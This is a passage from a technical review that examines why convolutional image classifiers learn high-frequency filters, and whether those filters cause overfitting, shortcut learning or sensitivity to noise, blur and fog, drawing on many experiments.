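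The principle sets only a minimum, and doesn't make training choose a filter like $B$, which exaggerates a checkerboard, over the averaging filter $A$. The three-pixel average still has two thirds of its energy below the line, and a chain of such averages suppresses fine detail further because their gains multiply. Caro and colleagues state a theorem that, in linear networks, smaller filters concentrate more of the combined filter's energy at high frequencies. Their preprint, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), outlines the proof using an upper limit on the combined filter's energy. An upper limit allows energy at high frequencies but doesn't require it, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

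In the most direct experiment, the researchers trained linear networks on grey CIFAR-10 images with filters ranging from 3×3 pixels to the full 32×32. The share of $\beta$'s energy at high frequencies fell as the filters grew, and filter size made a larger difference with three hidden layers than with one. They also trained locally connected networks, which have equally small filters but separate weights at each position. These networks had much less high-frequency energy than ordinary convolutional ones, especially when deep. The bias therefore depends on weight sharing as well as small filters.

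The pattern held for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It did not hold for MNIST (handwritten digits) or FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and on MNIST Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures. They attribute both exceptions to a lack of useful fine detail in the images. In the preprint's abstract, they call the effect independent of the training dataset, which the two exceptions contradict.

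### Signals planted at chosen frequencies

If small shared filters make fine detail easier to learn, they should help a network find a class signal hidden at high frequencies. The researchers tested this by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, in both the training and the test set. Each class had its own random pattern, confined to a low, medium or high band of frequencies, so the pattern was a perfect shortcut. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* gives these accuracies for linear networks, in per cent:

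| Network | Hidden layers | No signal | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size filters | 1 | 39.8 | 100 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-size filters | 3 | 40.1 | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Small filters, shared weights | 1 | 41.8 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Small filters, shared weights | 3 | 42.5 | 100 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Small filters, separate weights | 1 | 40.7 | 100 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
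| Small filters, separate weights | 3 | 42.2 | 100 | 47.4 | 54.7 |

Every network learned the low-frequency signal, but only the deeper network with small shared filters made nearly full use of the medium- and high-frequency signals. Fully connected networks, which appear in the preprint's version of the table, stayed between 41% and 46% in those two bands.

The table's columns are not comparable with each other. According to the preprint, the planted signal was scaled by 0.5 in the low band, 0.05 in the medium band and 0.0005 in the high band, to allow for the different strengths of those frequencies in the photographs. We therefore can't use the table to judge whether a given network learns high frequencies more easily than low ones. The comparison between architectures is sounder, but some of the gap could reflect training speed, because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately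 for each architecture and a faint signal takes a long time to learn.

These networks were also linear. Ortega Caro and colleagues tested nonlinear ones by planting signals at a random fifth of all frequencies, both high and low. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 98.8% with small filters, from 52.4% to 79.5% with full-size filters and from 48.5% to 59.6% in fully connected networks. This supports the idea that convolutional networks readily use signals made up of a few frequencies, but it provides little evidence about high frequencies in particular.

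### Transformers and other large models

Vision transformers, by comparison, cut an image into square patches and exchange information between the patches through attention, which calculates new mixing weights for each image instead of sliding a fixed filter across it. Caro and colleagues took a range of ready-made ImageNet models and measured the frequency below which half the energy of their adversarial perturbations lay. This frequency was highest for purely convolutional networks, lowest for transformers and in between for hybrids.

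A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, so it amounts to a convolution with filters the size of a patch. As the hypothesis predicts, transformers with 32-pixel patches had lower-frequency perturbations than those with 8- or 16-pixel patches. But the pretrained models may also differ in how they were trained, so the ImageNet results show only a correlation.

The preprint's CIFAR-10 experiments are better controlled. The researchers trained transformers to about 80% accuracy and stopped training a ResNet-18 when it reached a similar level. The transformers' perturbations had lower frequencies than the ResNet's, and giving each patch its own first-layer weights lowered the frequencies further. Attacks still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, so the shift to lower frequencies did not make the networks robust.

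Perturbations also reflect imperfectly what a network has learned. In the small networks, the correlation between the spectrum of the perturbations and that of $\beta$ ranged from 0.24 to 0.50. There is less evidence from the filters themselves. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes an 11-layer network with 7×7 filters that learned rather smooth filters in every layer when trained on ImageNet. That fits the explanation based on filter size, but the evidence is from visual inspection, and there was no matching network with 3×3 filters for comparison.

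### The frequencies in the training images

MNIST already suggests that the images matter as much as the architecture. Godfrey and colleagues explain why, starting with the simplest case, a one-layer linear model trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). If $\tau_f$ is the variance of the training images at frequency $f$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the weight at that frequency is approximately

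$$\hat v_f=\frac{\tau_f}{\tau_f+\lambda}\;\hat v_f^{\,0},$$

where $\hat v_f^{\,0}$ is the weight without a penalty. A frequency that barely varies from image to image can reduce the loss only through a large weight, which the penalty makes expensive. Suppose the variance falls as $1/f^2$ and $\lambda$ equals the variance at 10 cycles per image. The penalty then removes 1% of the weight at 1 cycle, half of it at 10 cycles and 99% at 100 cycles.

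They extended the analysis to deeper linear networks with full-size filters and tested its predictions on nonlinear networks, using CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured a network's sensitivity to a frequency by how much its output changed when they added a small amount of a sinusoid of that frequency to the image. VGG networks, which are plain stacks of small-filter layers, were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. VGG networks trained on images with the low frequencies removed were least sensitive near the cut-off and more sensitive on either side of it. In simpler networks with full-size filters, sensitivity matched the spectrum of the images more closely as depth and weight decay increased.

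*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found a similar result with the same intervention. Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images relied on broad shapes and blobs, while those trained on images without the six lowest frequency components relied on fine structure. These results are good causal evidence that the training images affect which frequencies a network uses.

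For ordinary photographs, however, this predicts sensitivity to low frequencies, not a surplus of high-frequency filters. This is consistent with Caro's results, because Caro and colleagues compared architectures, while Godfrey and colleagues compared frequencies within a network. A convolutional network can be most sensitive to low frequencies and still be more sensitive to high ones than a fully connected network is. It can also have many filters for fine detail without that detail dominating its output.

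The theory has gaps. Networks trained without low frequencies remained sensitive to the very lowest ones, which Godfrey and colleagues think is probably due to nonlinearity, small filters and pooling (merging the responses at neighbouring positions). The predictions can also fail in networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The theory is therefore least reliable for ResNets, which have these connections and for which the evidence of a mismatch with V1 is strongest.

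### Objectives that amplify faint detail

Photographs have little power at any one high frequency, but that power may still help to distinguish the classes. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) presents a theory in which the first features a network learns come from simple correlations between the pixels and the labels. Calculating these filters directly, without gradient descent, gives a colour-sensitive filter first and then filters for local contrast and edges. Several later filters resemble Laplacians, which subtract a pixel's neighbours from the pixel itself, as $B$ does. High-frequency filters can therefore arise from the images and labels, without any effect specific to gradient descent.

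Labels aren't necessary either. In contrastive learning, the training program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or adding noise. It trains the network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) derives the best filters for a network with one convolutional layer, assuming that image statistics are the same at every position.

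The derivation has three steps:

1. When statistics don't depend on position, the strengths of different frequencies are nearly independent of each other in a large image.
2. Keeping the outputs for different images apart works best when the outputs vary equally in every direction. Since photographs vary most at low frequencies, the network has to scale each frequency to compensate. The best output for frequency $k$ is
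$$y_k(x)=\frac{|\hat x(k)|^2}{g(k)},$$
where $|\hat x(k)|^2$ is the power in image $x$ and $g(k)$ is the average power over all images. A network can compute this with sinusoidal filters, by squaring their responses and averaging them over the image.
3. Noise in the altered versions limits how far this scaling can go. A frequency is of little use if its measured strength differs greatly between two versions of the same image.

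Under the $1/f^2$ law, the division in step 2 gives a frequency 100 times the weight of one a tenth as high. Without noise, any set of frequencies that survives the alterations is equally good. With noise, Torralba and Weiss find the best weights using the water-filling algorithm. It starts with no weight on any frequency, repeatedly adds a small amount wherever that lowers the loss most, and stops when it has used up a fixed total, which leaves many frequencies with no weight. For photographs, the network becomes most sensitive to middle frequencies, because low ones need little amplification and the highest are too faint to stand out from the noise.

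To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer networks with 256 filters of 11×11 pixels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six synthetic datasets. For a wide range of simple alterations, the filters became sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids. They resemble the unfading gratings in AlexNet's first layer, although AlexNet learned from labels. The filters were much more localised with the alterations that leading contrastive systems use, such as crops of random size and shape. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localised filters give more consistent outputs for the two versions of an image.

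The theory may also explain a case where the predictions of Godfrey and colleagues failed. They found that a contrastive objective could override the tendency of sensitivity to follow image power, as one would expect if the objective rewards a network for dividing by the power. But Torralba and Weiss analysed one layer trained without labels, whereas the ResNets in the comparison with V1 have many layers and learned to classify. Their result shows that an objective can favour fairly fine detail, but it doesn't show that this happened in those ResNets.

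### What networks learn first

Neural networks tend to fit slow variations before fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) reports the same order in a classifier's boundary between two classes.

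In these experiments, "frequency" means how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, not how rapidly brightness varies across an image. The results therefore don't show that networks learn blurry images first and fine detail later. The output of $B$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, which is a very smooth function, yet $B$ responds most to the finest patterns. A network whose answer switched back and forth between "cat" and "dog" as an image got brighter would have a high-frequency output, even though it was responding to overall brightness, the lowest spatial frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that researchers often confuse the two meanings, and that the dataset determines which spatial frequencies a network learns first.

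Training on photographs should usually fit low spatial frequencies first. Godfrey and colleagues explain that in linear regression, the weight on a component with variance $\tau$ approaches its final value as $1-e^{-\tau t}$, where $t$ is training time. If variance falls as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, a component at ten times the frequency takes 100 times as long to learn.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, looked for a link between the two meanings of frequency in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They altered the training labels by an amount that rose and fell with the strength of a chosen sinusoid in the image. The networks learned this rule most readily when the sinusoid had a low, but not zero, spatial frequency. The experiment varied the sinusoid directly, but it didn't show why low frequencies were easier to learn. They suggested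 the cause could be how densely the training images cover each direction, the weakness of high frequencies in photographs, the convolutional architecture, or some combination of these.

Evidence from larger networks gives less support to the idea that networks learn low frequencies first. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on heavily blurred images early and late in training. Neither network relied more on low frequencies early in training than late. The early tests came after ten passes through the training images for the ResNet and five for the transformer, so a brief low-frequency phase could already have ended.

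Even if networks learn low spatial frequencies first, that only explains why high-frequency filters might appear late, not why networks have more of them than V1 does.

### Noisy learning rules

Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned by backpropagation, which calculates exactly how each weight affects the loss. A brain probably can't do this, and neuroscientists have proposed rules that estimate the effect instead. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet with backpropagation and with two versions of such a rule. Both versions add random noise to the units' activity and measure how later activity changes. The plain version adds independent noise to each unit, while the other restricts the noise to patterns of activity that the network already produces.

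All three methods produced broadly Gabor-like first-layer filters, but those from the plain version also had prominent salt-and-pepper speckle, which appeared as extra high-frequency energy in their Fourier transforms. Random errors in the weight updates could produce such speckle, since independent errors at neighbouring pixels have a flat spectrum. Kang and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

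The learning rule can therefore cause high-frequency filters, but it doesn't explain the usual surplus in standard ResNets, which learn by backpropagation. Backpropagation produced no such speckle here. A more biologically plausible rule also doesn't necessarily make a network more like the brain. On a benchmark that compares models with later visual areas and with behaviour, backpropagation scored highest and the plain noise rule lowest.

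### Constraints on the visual cortex

The simplest difference between V1's input and a network's is that the eye's optics blur the image, and an infant's vision is even blurrier. Since networks become sensitive to the frequencies in their training images, training on blurred images should shift their sensitivity towards lower frequencies. Experiments by Godfrey and colleagues make this plausible, although they removed low frequencies rather than high ones. Blur also can't be the whole explanation. The optics let through 15 cycles per degree, which some V1 cells prefer, yet few cells prefer even the band around 8.75 cycles per degree.

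Neural noise has somewhat better support. Fine detail is faint, so noise of equal power at all frequencies masks it first. The contrastive theory shows how this can lead a network to favour middle frequencies, and most V1 cells also prefer frequencies in the middle of their range. However, Torralba and Weiss added noise to the images rather than to the units' responses, and they didn't compare their filters with recordings from V1. The noise in Kang's experiment had the opposite effect because the learning rule used it to estimate weight updates.

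The idea that wiring and energy demands keep high-frequency cells rare in the cortex is still mainly theoretical. If receptive fields keep their shape, covering the same area at double the preferred frequency takes about four times as many cells, and each needs its own connections and energy. Ordinary training adds no extra penalty for high-frequency filters. Caro's locally connected networks come closest to a test because, like the cortex, they share no weights between positions. They learned lower frequencies than convolutional networks did, which supports weight sharing as a cause of high-frequency filters. But their training didn't penalize connections or activity, so the result doesn't show that wiring and energy demands keep high-frequency cells rare.

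## Do high-frequency filters cause overfitting?

High-frequency filters might help a network memorise its training images, or they might let it use fine detail as a shortcut. Both are called overfitting, but each claim needs its own evidence. Most experiments also measure which frequencies a whole network uses, not which filters it has, so they test the filters' role only indirectly.

### Detail that people can barely see

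Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split test images into a low-frequency part, containing frequencies up to 12 cycles per image, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. In eight examples they show, the network correctly classified both the full image and the high-frequency part, which people can barely make out. It misclassified the low-frequency parts, which look almost identical to the originals.

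The researchers selected these eight images, so the examples show that such cases exist but not that they are common. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the network had never seen the images. The detail it used must carry information shared by images of the same class. For this reason, Wang, Wu and colleagues distinguish exploiting high frequencies from overfitting. The high accuracy that Yin and colleagues obtained with high-pass images also suggests that fine detail generalises.

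Another of their experiments seems to contradict this, but it doesn't show that high-frequency information fails to generalise to new images of the same kind. They trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on full images. Networks trained on low frequencies scored between 62% and 77%, depending on the cut-off. Those trained on high frequencies scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing would give 10%. The second group faced a much larger change at test time, since full images contain strong low frequencies that were absent from their training images.

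### Training on shuffled labels

To study memorisation, the same researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels. One cat might be labelled "truck" and another "frog", so the network could fit the labels only by memorising individual images. The network needed 300 passes through the training set to reach an accuracy that a network trained on true labels reached in 100.

During training, the researchers tested both networks on low-pass copies of the training images, with cut-offs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 cycles per image. The lowest cut-off keeps only about 5% of the sinusoids. After a single pass, the network trained on true labels classified about 40% of these blurry copies correctly. The network trained on shuffled labels hardly learned to classify them.

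Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that a network trained on true labels learns low frequencies first and then adds high ones, while a memorising network treats all frequencies equally. Their experiment supports the conclusion about true labels better than the one about memorisation. A memorising network may recover an image's label only when the input closely matches the original, so any large change might prevent it from doing so. The researchers didn't report the matching test on high-pass copies, so we can't tell whether memorisation depended on fine detail or on the image as a whole.

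More recent work makes the second explanation plausible. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 small convolutional networks on the same shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions were confident but differed from one network to the next, and accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on true labels mostly made the same predictions on new images. The differences between the shuffled-label networks were even greater when random pixels replaced the photographs, so they don't depend on the fine detail of photographs. A low-pass copy is also a new image, so a memorising network might well give it an arbitrary label.

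Experiments with shuffled labels show that a network can memorise when no other strategy works, but they don't show that it does so in ordinary training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise, and that some training constraints hinder memorisation without reducing their ability to learn from real data.

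Some evidence links high frequencies to textbook overfitting with true labels. When Wang, Wu and colleagues increased the batch size (the number of images used for each weight update), the gap between training and test accuracy shrank, and the network became less sensitive to the removal of high frequencies. But when they used mix-up, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, the network used much more high-frequency information without much change in test accuracy. Using more high-frequency information therefore doesn't necessarily make a network less accurate on new images from the same source.

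### First-layer filters of memorising networks

If high-frequency filters stored the memorised labels, training on random labels should produce distinctive filters. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, examined this for the first layer. They took image patches the size of a filter and found their principal components, the patterns along which the patches vary most. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the patches and $v_i$ are these components, then

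$$\Sigma_x=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,v_iv_i^{\top}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Sigma_w=\sum_i\tau_i^2\,v_iv_i^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the filters after training on random labels. In words, the filters vary along the same patterns as the patches, and training determines only how much they vary along each one.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and starting weights with no preferred direction. Random labels don't favor any direction either, so only the images can make one direction different from another. The match was still close with CIFAR-10, whose images aren't normally distributed. It was also close with true labels, perhaps because a tiny patch contains almost no information about the label. With both random and true labels, the filters' variation $\tau_i$ first rose and then fell as the patches' variation $\sigma_i$ increased.

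Networks trained first on random labels often learned true labels faster afterwards. In a simple network, replacing the trained first-layer filters with new ones drawn at random with the same covariance preserved almost all of the speed-up. The benefit therefore came from the filters' overall statistics, not from information about particular images.

Where training on random labels slowed later learning, Maennel and colleagues traced the problem mainly to later layers, where many units stopped responding to new images. This is fairly good evidence against blaming first-layer filters for memorisation. It isn't conclusive, since they didn't compare the number of high-frequency filters under true and random labels. They also didn't investigate why some of their networks ended with lower test accuracy after starting on random labels.

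### The case for high-frequency shortcuts

The argument about shortcuts goes back at least to *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017), which proposed that networks do well on test images partly because these share superficial cues with the training images. To test this, Jo and Bengio made two altered versions each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. One version was low-pass filtered, and the other lacked a random 10% of frequencies, the same ones in every image. People could still recognise what the altered images showed.

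Jo and Bengio trained deep ResNets on one version of the images (original, low-pass filtered or randomly filtered) and tested them on all three. Accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between test sets. In some cases, networks trained on the original images lost more than 18 points on low-pass images, and increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely helped. Since people could recognise the filtered images, these losses are good evidence that the networks relied on a shortcut. But not all of the losses are evidence of reliance on fine detail, because the random filter also removed low frequencies. Training on all three versions closed the gap, so it was avoidable with this architecture.

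Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that using high frequencies also forces a network to trade adversarial robustness for accuracy. Suppose the network classifies a photograph $x$ correctly but misclassifies the low-pass copy $x_l$, although a person sees the same object in both. If an attacker is allowed to make changes larger than the distance between $x$ and $x_l$, the copy is a successful attack, so the network can't be both accurate and robust on that photograph.

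This follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't rule out a different network that classifies both versions correctly, and it applies only if the attacker is allowed to make changes large enough to remove all the fine detail, which standard tests of tiny perturbations may not permit.

The experiments show a trade-off in practice between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 70.7% but raised accuracy from 0.3% to 40.3% under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. The adversarially trained network was also less sensitive to the loss of frequencies above 12 cycles per image. Smoothing a trained network's first-layer filters also lowered clean accuracy and improved resistance to attacks, which is more direct evidence that filters matter for adversarial robustness.

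### Planted pixels and noise

In natural photographs, it's hard to know which details predict the label. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, therefore added their own cues to CIFAR-10 images, which they had enlarged to 224×224 pixels. They used three kinds:

- Salt-and-pepper noise turned between 3% and 6% of pixels black or white, with a different proportion for each class.
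- Additive noise changed every pixel by a random amount, with a different average for each class.
- A single coloured pixel appeared at roughly the same place in every image of a class.

They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101 on the altered images and tested them with the cue present, absent, or replaced by another class's cue. Both networks were almost perfect with the cue present and generally fell to near chance without it, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better when the missing cue was the single pixel. With a misleading pixel or misleading salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy was at or below chance because the networks tended to predict the class the cue indicated. With additive noise, oddly, the networks did worse with no cue than with a misleading one.

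Training first on unaltered images did not stop the networks from relying on the pixel. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on such images until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, then continued training with the pixel added. Accuracy fell to zero with a misleading pixel and was close to chance without any pixel. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. The network learned to recognise the other seven with almost 90% accuracy but still relied on the pixel for those three.

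A less reliable cue had a smaller effect. When 90% of training images contained the pixel, accuracy on images without it was about 70%, compared with 90% for a network trained without the pixel. Even when only 70% contained it, accuracy was still below that of the network trained without it. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, made the problem worse.

These experiments are strong evidence that networks use shortcuts when the training data contain them, but the cues were not all high-frequency. A single bright pixel contains all frequencies equally. Salt-and-pepper noise also has a roughly flat spectrum, although it stands out most at high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. The additive noise varied by only 4 brightness levels either side of its average, while that average ranged from −50 to 50 across the classes. Its main cue was therefore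 overall brightness, the lowest frequency, which a network could use without any high-frequency filters.

### Finding frequency shortcuts in photographs

A separate group looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, define a frequency shortcut as a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. Their method has three steps:

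1. They delete one frequency from all test images of a class and record how much the network's loss rises. They repeat this for every frequency.
2. They keep the 5% of frequencies whose removal raises the loss most. These form the class's dominant frequency map.
3. They remove all other frequencies from the test images of every class and run the network again.

The true positive rate is the share of images from the chosen class that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of images from other classes that it assigns to the chosen class. If both are high, the few remaining frequencies push the network towards that class regardless of the object in the image.

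The researchers applied this to ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These are some of the highest rates they found:

| Network | Class | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, trained with altered textures | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |

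The zebra and container ship shortcuts consisted mainly of texture, while the Siamese cat shortcut was closer to shape. The cat shortcut became much stronger after the researchers replaced the textures in the training images to encourage the use of shape, so removing one shortcut can lead a network to learn another. A vision transformer also recognised 92% of container ships from the frequencies that a ResNet-18 relied on, with 25% false positives. Since transformers don't rely on stacks of small sliding filters, this suggests that the images are a common cause.

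Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues used synthetic images to test more clearly whether shortcuts must be high-frequency. They built four datasets, each with one class that contained only a single band of frequencies, ranging from the lowest band in one dataset to the highest in another. In all four, a ResNet-18 learned to recognise that class first. Networks usually learn low frequencies first from photographs, but here they learned high ones just as readily when those distinguished a class.

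### Shortcuts on new test sets

To test whether shortcuts carry over, the same researchers collected paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions of related objects. Networks trained on container ships and zebras had to label fishing vessels as container ships and horses as zebras. ResNet-18 did so for 43% of the fishing vessels but only 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% across all classes. The researchers attribute this to texture, since fishing vessels share textures with container ships but horses have no stripes.

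The horse result is weak evidence of a harmful shortcut, because a horse is not a zebra and a person might also refuse to call it one. High scores can also be misleading. Using only the dominant frequencies for Siamese cats, the ResNet-18 trained with altered textures classified 93% of tabby cats as cats, but it also classified 74% of the other images as cats.

A larger follow-up gives better evidence that the effect depends on the test set. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for shortcuts in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested random combinations of large blocks of the spectrum, kept the best and repeated the search with smaller blocks. Unlike deleting frequencies one at a time, this can find frequencies that matter only in combination. The search found strong shortcuts for six ImageNet-10 classes, compared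 with two for the 2023 method.

Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on new ImageNet-style photographs and on ImageNet-C, both of which largely preserve texture. They had lower accuracy on artistic depictions, which don't. CCT, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, relied on shortcuts more than the other models tested. It still scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with similar accuracy on clean images. Relying on a few frequencies therefore doesn't always make a network fragile under common corruptions.

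These comparisons don't prove that shortcuts improve robustness, because classes with distinctive textures may simply be easier to recognise. The 2025 study also uses only true positives to decide whether a class has a shortcut, so it could include classes that a network tends to choose for any heavily filtered image.

### Which frequencies matter varies by dataset

Many comparisons of low and high frequencies depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Low frequencies carry most of the energy in photographs, so cutting the spectrum in the middle leaves two parts with very unequal energy. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into five or ten bands of equal energy. They removed one band at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks.

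On CIFAR-10, removing the third or fourth of five frequency bands did the most damage, and on SVHN it was the second or third. On larger ImageNet images of animals, lower bands mattered most. Lower bands also tended to matter more for face recognition, although the second band was sometimes the most important. The pattern changed much more between datasets than between architectures, and network depth had little effect. Abello and colleagues found "no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias" and thought the results looked more like a preference for middle frequencies.

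The researchers measured a frequency's energy by its amplitude instead of the square, so the low bands still contained more power and removing them changed the pixels more. Relative to the size of this change, removing middle or high bands reduced accuracy more in every dataset. Low frequencies can therefore matter most to a network's overall accuracy, even though an attacker can do more damage with a change of the same size to high ones.

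The strongest counterexample comes from tasks in which fine texture should matter most. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, published in June 2026, examined networks that classify images of subjects such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and retraining the networks raised accuracy on new images from the same source by up to 10%.

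On images of ground surfaces, removing only the lowest-frequency component, which is the image's average colour, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 69% to 76%, averaged over six training settings. The network had been relying on average colour even though finer texture was a better guide to the surface. On CIFAR-10, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6%.

Mild fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, lowered accuracy by up to 70% on the texture tasks. Removing low frequencies from the images regained up to 40%. Gaussian blur had little effect on the original networks but sometimes hurt those retrained without low frequencies, which depended more on fine detail. The shortcut also extended beyond convolutional networks. Removing low frequencies improved ordinary test accuracy in ten of twelve cases across three datasets and four architectures, including two vision transformers.

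The gain on new images from the same source looks like a reduction in textbook overfitting, which would implicate low frequencies rather than high ones. But the gain may instead come from rescaling the images after the low frequencies were removed, which raised the contrast of the remaining detail and could have made it easier to learn.

### Separating the filters from the data

Together, these experiments provide little evidence that high-frequency filters cause memorisation. They provide stronger evidence that networks use fine detail as a shortcut, but mainly when it helps predict the label in the training images. When brightness or average colour predicts the label, networks use that instead.

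Filters still affect which shortcuts a network can use, as Caro and colleagues showed by planting signals in the same images for every architecture. Malhotra and colleagues also found that fixed Gabor filters in the first layer made a network rely much less on planted cues. Neither result shows that the high-frequency filters in an ordinary trained network cause its errors. Training may produce those filters because fine detail predicts the label, in which case the filters and the errors have a common cause.

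To separate the effect of the filters from that of the training data, researchers would need to vary each independently. They could make one training set by randomly swapping the high-frequency parts of images from different classes, so that only coarse structure predicts the label. Swapping the low-frequency parts instead would give a second set in which only fine detail predicts the label. They could train a network on each set, freeze its first-layer filters, and then train new later layers on both sets. The four resulting combinations of filters and data could be tested on new images with fine detail intact, missing or misleading.

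If high-frequency filters cause overfitting, a network with filters learned from fine detail should be sensitive to misleading detail even when its later layers were trained only on images where detail is uninformative. If the training data are the cause instead, the later layers should learn to ignore that detail, and swapping the filters should make little difference. Comparing training accuracy with accuracy on new images from the same dataset would also show whether either kind of filter increases memorisation.

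## Which distortions hurt a network that relies on high frequencies?

A network that relies on fine detail should cope badly with noise and blur but may cope better with fog.

### One signal, two filters

Take a single row of pixels and two filters with three weights each:

$$\ell=\tfrac14\,(1,\,2,\,1),\qquad h=\tfrac14\,(-1,\,2,\,-1).$$

The filter $\ell$ averages neighbouring pixels, and $h$ responds to differences between them. At angular frequency $\omega$ ($2\pi$ times the number of cycles per pixel), their gains are $(1+\cos\omega)/2$ and $(1-\cos\omega)/2$.

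Let the signal be a strong slow wave plus a faint fast one, a rough imitation of a photograph. The slow wave has amplitude 1 at $\omega=\pi/8$, and the fast one has amplitude 0.1 at $7\pi/8$. Across a 224-pixel image, these would be 14 and 98 cycles. The gain of $\ell$ is 0.962 for the slow wave and 0.038 for the fast one, and the gains of $h$ are the same two numbers swapped. A wave of amplitude $a$ has power $a^2/2$, so the signal power after each filter is

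$$P_\ell=\frac{0.962^2+0.0038^2}{2}\approx 0.463,\qquad P_h=\frac{0.038^2+0.0962^2}{2}\approx 0.0054.$$

Adding white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the image a noise variance of 0.01. Because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, a filter multiplies this variance by the sum of the filter's squared weights. That sum is $6/16$ for both filters, so the noise variance is 0.00375 after either one. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 50 before filtering, about 123 after $\ell$, and about 1.4 after $h$, because $h$ passes much less of the signal.

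Blur does damage differently, by removing almost all the fine detail. Blurring the signal with $\ell$ leaves the slow wave at 0.962 but shrinks the fast one from 0.1 to 0.0038. If the blurred signal then passes through $h$, the output has 87% less power than it would without the blur, and nearly all the remaining power comes from the slow wave. If it passes through $\ell$ instead, the output loses only 7% of its power.

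A low-frequency disturbance reverses the ranking of $\ell$ and $h$. With a wave of amplitude 0.5 at $\omega=\pi/16$ added as a crude stand-in for fog, the ratio of signal power to disturbance power is 3.8 after $\ell$ and about 460 after $h$.

These ratios indicate which filter a distortion harms more, but they can't predict how many images a network will misclassify, because a network combines many filters and its later layers can average a noisy response over many positions.

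### Testing a network one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues measured the sensitivity of whole networks by adding single waves to the test images. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a pattern that contains only the frequency $(i,j)$, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The altered image is

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the size of the wave and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, drawn separately for each colour channel. The error rate on these images gives one point of a Fourier heat map. Repeating the test for every frequency fills in the map, which has the lowest frequencies at its centre.

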